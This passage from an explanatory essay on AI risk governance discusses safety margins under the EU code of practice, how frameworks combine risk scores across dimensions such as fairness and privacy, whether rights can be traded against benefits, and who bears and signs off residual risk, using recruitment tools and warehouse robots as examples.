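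The company then applies its criteria with a safety margin. The margin must allow for changes in the model's abilities after the assessment, tests that miss some of what the model can do, and safeguards that users bypass or someone switches off. Suppose a company's tier begins when a model solves 50 per cent of a set of dangerous laboratory problems, and the model solves 40 per cent. If better tools have raised earlier models' scores by 15 points after release, the company should plan for 55 per cent and treat the tier as reached.

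If a risk is not acceptable, the company has to add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model, or take other suitable measures, and then assess the risk again before proceeding.

The Code is more definite than Article 9 because it contains an explicit margin and a rule for stopping. But the developer still defines the risk tiers, chooses the margin and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must justify all three to the Commission's AI Office, which can question them. The Code has no common limit comparable to HSE's 1 in 1,000, so each developer's own thresholds remain the starting point.

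### Adding up different kinds of risk

The overall risk is harder to judge when the risks differ in kind. A recruitment tool may discriminate, leak personal data and give reasons that nobody understands, and there is no natural unit for measuring all three.

Poretschkin and colleagues divide trustworthiness into six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The assessor first determines how much protection the application needs in each dimension. A recruitment tool needs a lot of protection for fairness, while a system that inspects car bodies may need hardly any. For each risk area within a dimension, the developers set objectives and criteria, document their measures and argue that the measures are enough. The assessor judges the remaining risk in each area, summarises the findings for each dimension, and finally weighs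 the dimensions against each other.

Measures that reduce one risk can increase another, so the assessor has to weigh the risks together. If a recruitment tool's developers delete all data on ethnic origin, they reduce the privacy risk, but they can no longer check directly whether the tool rejects one group more often. The assessor might accept a somewhat higher privacy risk, with strict access controls, so that the developers can test the tool for fairness. The protection requirements give each dimension a rough weight, but there is no formula, so two assessors could reach different conclusions and would have to compare their reasons.

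Researchers compared twelve assessment frameworks from several countries and found no agreed scheme for combining risks. The frameworks came from governments, standards bodies, industry associations and AI institutes. The researchers excluded company frameworks and purely academic proposals. They started with countries that had at least five AI policies in an OECD database, and also searched EU websites and earlier reviews. They recorded how each framework treats risk and benefit, whether the context changes how risks combine, whether it assigns numbers, and how detailed its instructions are. They then examined five frameworks closely.

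Most of the frameworks encourage numerical scores, but these mostly come from verbal scales, such as one point for "little to no impact" and two for "moderate". Few explain how to combine the scores. Those that do use one of three rules: take the highest score, take the average, or add some scores and subtract others.

The rule for combining risk scores can reverse a ranking. Suppose one recruitment tool scores 4 for fairness risk and 1 in each of the other five dimensions, while another scores 2 in all six. The first tool is worse if the rule takes the highest score (4 against 2), but the second is worse if it takes the average (2 against 1.5). Averaging allows good data protection to compensate for serious discrimination, whereas taking the highest score leaves out every dimension except the worst.

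None of the three rules changes its weights to suit the application. The frameworks that do consider context give only general advice on combining risks. The researchers therefore recommend profiles for particular uses, in which legal, ethical and technical experts would set the weight of each dimension. They also recommend standard lists of technical weaknesses for each type of model. These would make assessments of two recruitment tools easier to compare, though someone would still have to choose the weights. The researchers recommend the Fraunhofer catalogue as a possible starting point, but some of them had worked on it, so their preference for its approach is not independent evidence in its favour.

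### Can anyone trade a right against a benefit?

The legal scholar Margot Kaminski objects to treating violations of rights as another risk to quantify. Nobody can measure them the way engineers measure collisions, and adding up effects across society can obscure the people who are harmed and never compensated. A right is also supposed to protect a person even when everyone else would gain from ignoring it. Rejecting disabled applicants would be unacceptable even if it made hiring faster for thousands of others.

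The usual reply is that anyone who deploys a system trades risk against benefit anyway. Employers accept that some applicants will be treated unfairly, whether they use recruitment software or human recruiters. The European ALARA Network's *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* argues that people must somehow balance safety against the benefits they would otherwise forgo, and that the three regions of tolerability apply whether or not a risk is quantifiable. Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, describes the Act as a compromise between protecting fundamental rights and gaining the expected benefits of AI.

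This reply shows that a choice is unavoidable, but not that calculation is the right way to make it. European courts routinely decide whether an interference with a right is justified without putting a monetary value on it. They ask whether the interference has a legitimate aim, whether a milder measure would be enough, and whether it is proportionate. Some rights, such as the right not to be tortured, cannot be balanced against other interests.

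Counting the people a system wrongs is still useful, because it doesn't put a price on them. Suppose 1,000 suitable people apply for jobs, 50 of them disabled. Tool A wrongly rejects 3 per cent of every group, or 30 people in total. Tool B wrongly rejects only 20 people, but five of them are disabled, so it rejects 10 per cent of the disabled applicants and about 1.6 per cent of the others. A rule against discrimination would probably exclude B unless its maker could correct or justify the difference, and nobody would have noticed the problem without the counts. The objection is therefore convincing against a single score that mixes rights with savings, but much weaker against measurement.

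### Who bears the risk and who signs

In the comparison with forklifts, expected deaths fell by half because the drivers, who had carried most of the risk, are no longer in the hall. But the pickers' risk rose from 1 in 200,000 a year to 1 in 80,000. Considering only the total can therefore hide a shift of risk to people who had no say in it.

HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* deals with such transfers by weighing the added risk against the measure's benefit. In its example, a chemical site replaces a large storage tank with drums, which makes the neighbours safer but exposes the operators who change the drums to more danger. For the robots, the ultrasonic sensor would largely solve the problem by cutting a picker's risk to about 1 in 800,000, lower than it was with forklifts. The pickers' representatives would have had good reason to insist on the sensor, and a company is more likely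 to hear about it in time if it consults them before the purchase.

Whoever signs for the remaining risk needs the power to reject it and enough money to order another safeguard. A safety engineer who can only advise should sign for the risk estimate, and a manager with a budget should sign for the decision on whether to accept the risk. The draft standard makes management responsible for the policy for setting acceptance criteria. Under the AI Act, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and takes responsibility for the system's compliance.

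The provider can sign off on the remaining risk only for the use it has described. If a warehouse loads a robot beyond the limit in its manual, it creates a different risk, and someone at the warehouse has to sign off on that.
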